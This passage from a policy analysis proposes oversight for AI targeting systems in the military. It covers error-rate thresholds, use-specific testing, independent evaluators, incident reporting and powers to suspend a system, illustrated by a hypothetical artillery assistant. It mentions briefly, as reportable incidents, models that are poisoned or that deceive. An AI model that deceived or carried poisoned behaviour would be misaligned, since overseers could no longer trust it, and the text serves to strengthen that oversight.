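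The policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), contains the fullest set of measures for such a layer. It makes four recommendations:

- Update Directive 3000.09 to cover decision support. Each engagement would have one accountable person in the chain of command, and operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage. The Pentagon would also keep logs and readable records of the system's reasoning, and legal reviews would be compulsory.
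- Pay for research on reliability and security. This includes more testing now, automated tools to find and fix tampering, a pilot secure data centre, and simulated "military ranges" that show how a system behaves under time pressure or in a crisis that could escalate.
- Set purchasing standards, so that suppliers have to show that their systems resist manipulation and follow their operators' intent, and declare any limits on how well people can interpret them.
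- Train operators, commanders and technical staff to recognise how these systems fail.

The memo needs no new category, which makes it easier to adopt. But it sets no minimum time for a careful review and no maximum error rate, and it gives nobody the power to withdraw a system.

| | Stand-alone category | Weapons-misuse subcategory | Military layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Can include lawful use and honest mistakes | Good for armed groups and exports, poor for a state's own use | Broad, but limited to harms that existing teams recognise |
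| Double counting | High for cyber and nuclear uses | Moderate, mostly with cyber | Low if each team keeps its own results |
| Ease of testing | Hard, because it needs trained operators and military data | Easiest, because testers can adapt existing capability tests | Mixed |
| Ownership | Clear | Clear in a company, less so in a defence ministry | Weak, because several teams share the work |
| Political feasibility | Difficult | Fairly easy for companies | Easiest in the United States |

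Congress has already enacted something like a layer. According to Lawfare, section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defence act requires a department-wide assessment framework with testing procedures, security requirements and "compliance with ethical principles". Gillibrand's bill would require much more, while the administration wants to move faster. Some Democrats share her worry, including Senator Ruben Gallego, who told NOTUS he did not want the department to "move so fast" that it failed to think through the consequences.

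The best reason for a defence ministry to choose a stand-alone category anyway is that it would make one team responsible. When five teams each own part of a targeting system, each can assume that another has checked the database. The ministry could keep the category small by covering only systems that select or recommend targets or ways to attack them, and by reusing the cyber and loss-of-control tests that other teams already run. To avoid double counting, it could record each incident once, under the category whose owner was best placed to prevent it. An AI company rarely sees how officers use its model on a classified network, so a subcategory for misuse by armed groups is a more realistic start for the company.

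### Thresholds without uplift

Official standards for human control rely heavily on adjectives such as "appropriate". American and British policies both use that word, and NATO's principles, as The Cove quotes them, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". A threshold needs to be more precise, so that a system can fail it.

For CBRN weapons, Raman and colleagues set the threshold at a model that is substantially more useful to an attacker than baseline sources such as scientific literature and technical manuals. This measure of uplift gives the wrong result when the user is a state. Suppose one targeting tool helps an army find twice as many rocket launchers with no extra mistakes, while another finds no more launchers than before but mistakes three times as many buses for launchers. Under an uplift test, the first tool would count as a risk and the second would not.

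Some of Raman and colleagues' other advice transfers well. Thresholds should leave a margin of safety, and testers can require the upper end of the confidence interval, as well as the average, to stay within the limit. They also warn against judging a new model only by comparison with existing ones, because small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

Error rates in a stated use could replace uplift as the measure of risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, by two researchers at the AI Now Institute, points to Safety Integrity Levels, a scale engineers use for safety-critical equipment. Each level sets a range for how often a system may fail when people need it to work. The table applies the scale to the 13,000 targets that American forces hit in the first 38 days of the Iran war, counting each wrong target as one failure.

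| Safety Integrity Level | Permitted failure rate | Wrong targets among 13,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 130 to 1,300 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 13 to 130 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1 to 13 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | About 1 at most |

Human analysts might not reach even the lowest level. In the older Pentagon data on Maven, analysts identified objects correctly 84% of the time, and level 1 requires at least 90%. The AI Now paper rejects human performance as a benchmark because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That is a good reason not to accept software merely because it matches people on average. But in targeting, the alternative may be a tired analyst, and refusing a tool that makes half as many mistakes could lead to more deaths. A ministry could set a fixed maximum error rate and also require the software to do at least as well as the staff who do the job now.

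Time for human review is another possible threshold. American forces hit about 340 targets a day in Iran. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take 57 hours of work a day, or about seven analysts on eight-hour shifts. A headquarters with three analysts would be limited to the 144 targets a day they could review, however many the software could produce.

Neither threshold addresses the danger that two armies' accurate systems could provoke each other. That danger mostly calls for confidence-building measures of the kind Founders Pledge supports.

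Someone would also have to set the risk thresholds. The AI Now paper draws on Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, who thought that in a democracy, technical experts should calculate a risk but let others decide whether to accept it. The paper accuses AI companies of doing both. Many specialists seem to share the concern. In a survey cited by Raman and colleagues, between 51% and 78% of experts wanted third parties to set the thresholds.

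### Tests for a stated use

The AI Now paper argues that the industry's usual tests can't show whether a military system is safe enough. Armed forces have long relied on test and evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Verification checks that a system meets its specification, including its safety requirements. Validation checks that it does its job without unacceptable risk in the conditions where people will use it. Both require a stated use for the system. An aviation regulator, for example, certifies a particular aircraft design against particular requirements.

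Capability evaluations, in contrast, score a model on general tasks, and red-teaming probes it for harmful outputs, often without specifying where the system will operate or whom a failure would hurt. The paper makes a similar complaint about "safety cases". In engineering, a safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for one use in one environment. According to the paper, Google DeepMind's framework treats a safety case as a way to set a safety target, when its purpose is to prove that a system has met one.

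Testing the whole system matters because errors accumulate. If one program translates an intercepted call, another identifies the target and a third estimates civilian harm, and each is right 95% of the time, all three will be right only 86% of the time, assuming their errors are independent. The Israeli military reportedly estimated how many civilians were in an area by counting mobile phones, which misses children without phones and anyone whose battery is flat. A language model that passed every general benchmark could still give a commander a bad casualty estimate based on that count.

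The argument is convincing about fitness for use, but capability tests are still useful. TEVV starts from a list of what a system should do, and a general-purpose model can do many things that aren't on the list, such as breaking into a computer network. Cyber and loss-of-control evaluations are better at finding those abilities, so a targeting system built on such a model needs both kinds of test.

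Gupta and Reddie's benchmarks come closer to TEVV than most benchmarks do. Each specifies the data, performance measures, operating context and hardware. A military benchmark might use aerial images to measure precision (the share of flagged objects that really are targets) and recall (the share of real targets the system finds) as the sensors degrade or an enemy jams them. The hardware matters because, as Li and colleagues found, compressing a model to fit a small device can sharply reduce its performance.

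Drinkall adds measures for systems that recommend attacks: how often a model chooses civilian objects, how often it chooses dual-use objects (those with both civilian and military uses), and the average and highest civilian casualty values of its choices. The highest value matters because a model with a low average can still make one catastrophic recommendation. A limit of zero would make sense for civilian objects but not for dual-use ones, since a bridge that carries tanks may be a lawful target.

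Strict limits on error rates also require large tests. To be 95% confident that an error rate is below 1%, testers need about 300 trials without an error. They need about 3,000 for a limit of 0.1% and about 30,000 for 0.01%. Software can process 30,000 images overnight, but no army will run 30,000 exercises with human analysts, so evaluators would know much more about the software than about the people who check it.

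### Who tests, who reports and who can stop a system

The evaluator should be independent of the programme and needs a security clearance, because realistic tests use classified data. Gupta and Reddie suggest that the National AI Research Resource, a government programme that gives researchers computing power, host models on computers with no outside connection, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation design the tests. But their description of the center's expertise mentions only cyber and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Someone with targeting experience would have to write the military tests.

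The Pentagon's new assessment team has better access but less independence, because the officer who leads it also promotes military AI. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) notes that the chief digital and AI officer leads the team, which must assess major systems by 2028 and closes by 2030. The House draft would require the same officer to create a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the current officer, Cameron Stanley, announced a network of AI agents in June to support commanders, including in targeting.

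The timetable is also awkward. The Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Pentagon, listed agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" among its projects for fiscal 2026, which ended in September. The assessment framework is not due until June 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

For incident reports, the House draft would set up a programme to track, analyse and fix AI failures from development to operation. The US Senate bill defines a "covered incident" in detail, but mostly in terms of security and the model's behaviour, such as stolen model files, poisoned data and deception. The definition does not list an attack on the wrong building, so the strike on the school in Minab might have qualified only if the secretary had decided that it should.

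A useful reporting scheme would include near misses. It would also include the total number of recommendations, because ten errors would be alarming in 100 recommendations but might be better than any human staff could manage in 100,000.

Finally, someone must be able to stop a system. Raman and colleagues point out that crossing a threshold need not always mean a complete halt. An army could keep the system out of cities, cap its output or return to an earlier version. The supplier can't hold this power because President Trump's June memorandum forbids companies from disabling AI that American forces depend on. A field commander has strong reasons to keep a useful tool running. The evaluator could instead have the power to suspend approval. The defense secretary could overrule the evaluator, but only in writing, for a limited time and with notice to Congress.

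### From purchase to incident report

Suppose an army wants an assistant that ranks suspected rocket launchers for an artillery headquarters. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), risk management normally begins with planning, when planners state the intended use, the operating conditions and the acceptable level of risk before anyone analyses or reduces the risks. One of the paper's examples of a safety goal is "no single failure shall cause loss of life". Artillery is meant to kill, so the army has to rewrite the goal to require that no single failure lead to fire on anything except an approved military target.

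The contract limits the assistant to launchers in open country, images less than six hours old and 60 recommendations a day. The supplier must keep logs and declare every change to the model. No more than 1% of recommendations may point to a civilian object, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval must also be within that limit.

Evaluators test the assistant on images the supplier has never seen, with farm lorries, buses and decoys in realistic numbers. They find six errors in 1,000 recommendations. That is 0.6%, but the upper limit of the confidence interval is about 1.3%, so the assistant fails. They run a larger test and find 18 errors in 3,000. The error rate is the same, but the upper limit is now about 0.95%, so the assistant passes.

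Next, the evaluators insert 100 false recommendations into an exercise, and the analysts approve 30 of them. If the analysts approve false recommendations at the same rate in war and the guns fire at every approved target, 0.18% of all recommendations will lead to an attack on a civilian object. At 60 recommendations a day, that is about three attacks a month, even though the system met its threshold. The defence minister has to decide whether this is acceptable, given how many people the enemy's launchers kill. The minister orders a second analyst to check each target. If the two analysts make mistakes independently, the expected number of attacks falls to about one a month. The minister accepts this, and the army makes an operations officer accountable for each engagement.

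Three months later, the supplier offers a model that finds more launchers. Before anyone uses it, evaluators rerun the image tests overnight, a step much like the "rapid revalidation" in the House draft.

In the fifth month, the guns hit a lorry carrying grain and kill two people. According to the logs, the image was 19 hours old. An officer had switched off the age limit during an offensive and raised the daily cap to 150. The two analysts had spent 40 seconds each on the target. The operations officer files a report with the model version, the age of each source, the warnings on the screen and the time spent on review. The report also lists every other recommendation since the change, so that investigators can look for similar mistakes. The evaluator suspends the assistant until engineers prevent any headquarters from switching off the age limit. Another capability test would not have found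 the problem, because the model had performed as well as it did in testing.

### Practical objections

The Pentagon already has many formal oversight requirements. Besides Directive 3000.09, legal reviews and the section 1533 team, the fiscal 2026 act gives Congress more insight into the department's use of autonomous weapons, including its legal analysis. Under other sections, each intelligence agency must track the safety, lawfulness and trustworthiness of its AI and follow risk-based testing standards for common uses. Another review could add paperwork without improving the tests. A sensible category would put the existing evidence for each system in one file and add only what is missing. Much may be missing for targeting software, since NOTUS reports that Directive 3000.09 has no specific testing protocols for AI. If the section 1533 framework sets error limits next year, a new category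 would add much less, though someone would still need to be responsible for it after the team closes.

Secrecy is harder to get around, because an enemy who learns that a system fails in fog will attack in fog. Gupta and Reddie suggest publishing how each benchmark works and the aggregate results, with narrow redactions for security. A ministry could also publish how many systems it reviewed, refused and suspended. The public would still have to trust the evaluators, who depend on the government for their clearances. Even a cleared evaluator would need a legal right to see the company's model and the army's records of its use.

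Safeguards could also take away an army's advantage if faster wars require more autonomy, as the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine suggests. The AI Now paper argues that untested AI is a military weakness because enemies can exploit its flaws. This is true of hacked or unreliable systems, but some safeguards do slow an army down. With the same staff, an army that spends ten minutes on each target will attack fewer targets than one that spends 20 seconds. An emergency procedure would reduce the harm from delays before deployment, but a minimum review time limits the pace of attacks by design. A government that adopts a minimum review time has to accept that limit in order to make fewer mistakes.

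Critics of military AI may object that a category would legitimise it. Companies could use a certificate to sell weapons, much as Israeli start-ups already advertise AI weapons as "battle-tested", according to the AI Now Institute. Gupta and Reddie admit that benchmarks could entrench a narrow idea of security that serves states and ignores harm to civilians. The AI Now Institute sees a strong case for a moratorium on military uses of AI until rigorous evidence provides sufficient assurance. But even a moratorium would need thresholds and tests to determine when the evidence was sufficient. The disagreement is mainly about what armies may do in the meantime, and a category can be as strict on that as its makers want. It could bar armies from using any system that has not passed, and ban some uses outright, such as launching a nuclear weapon.
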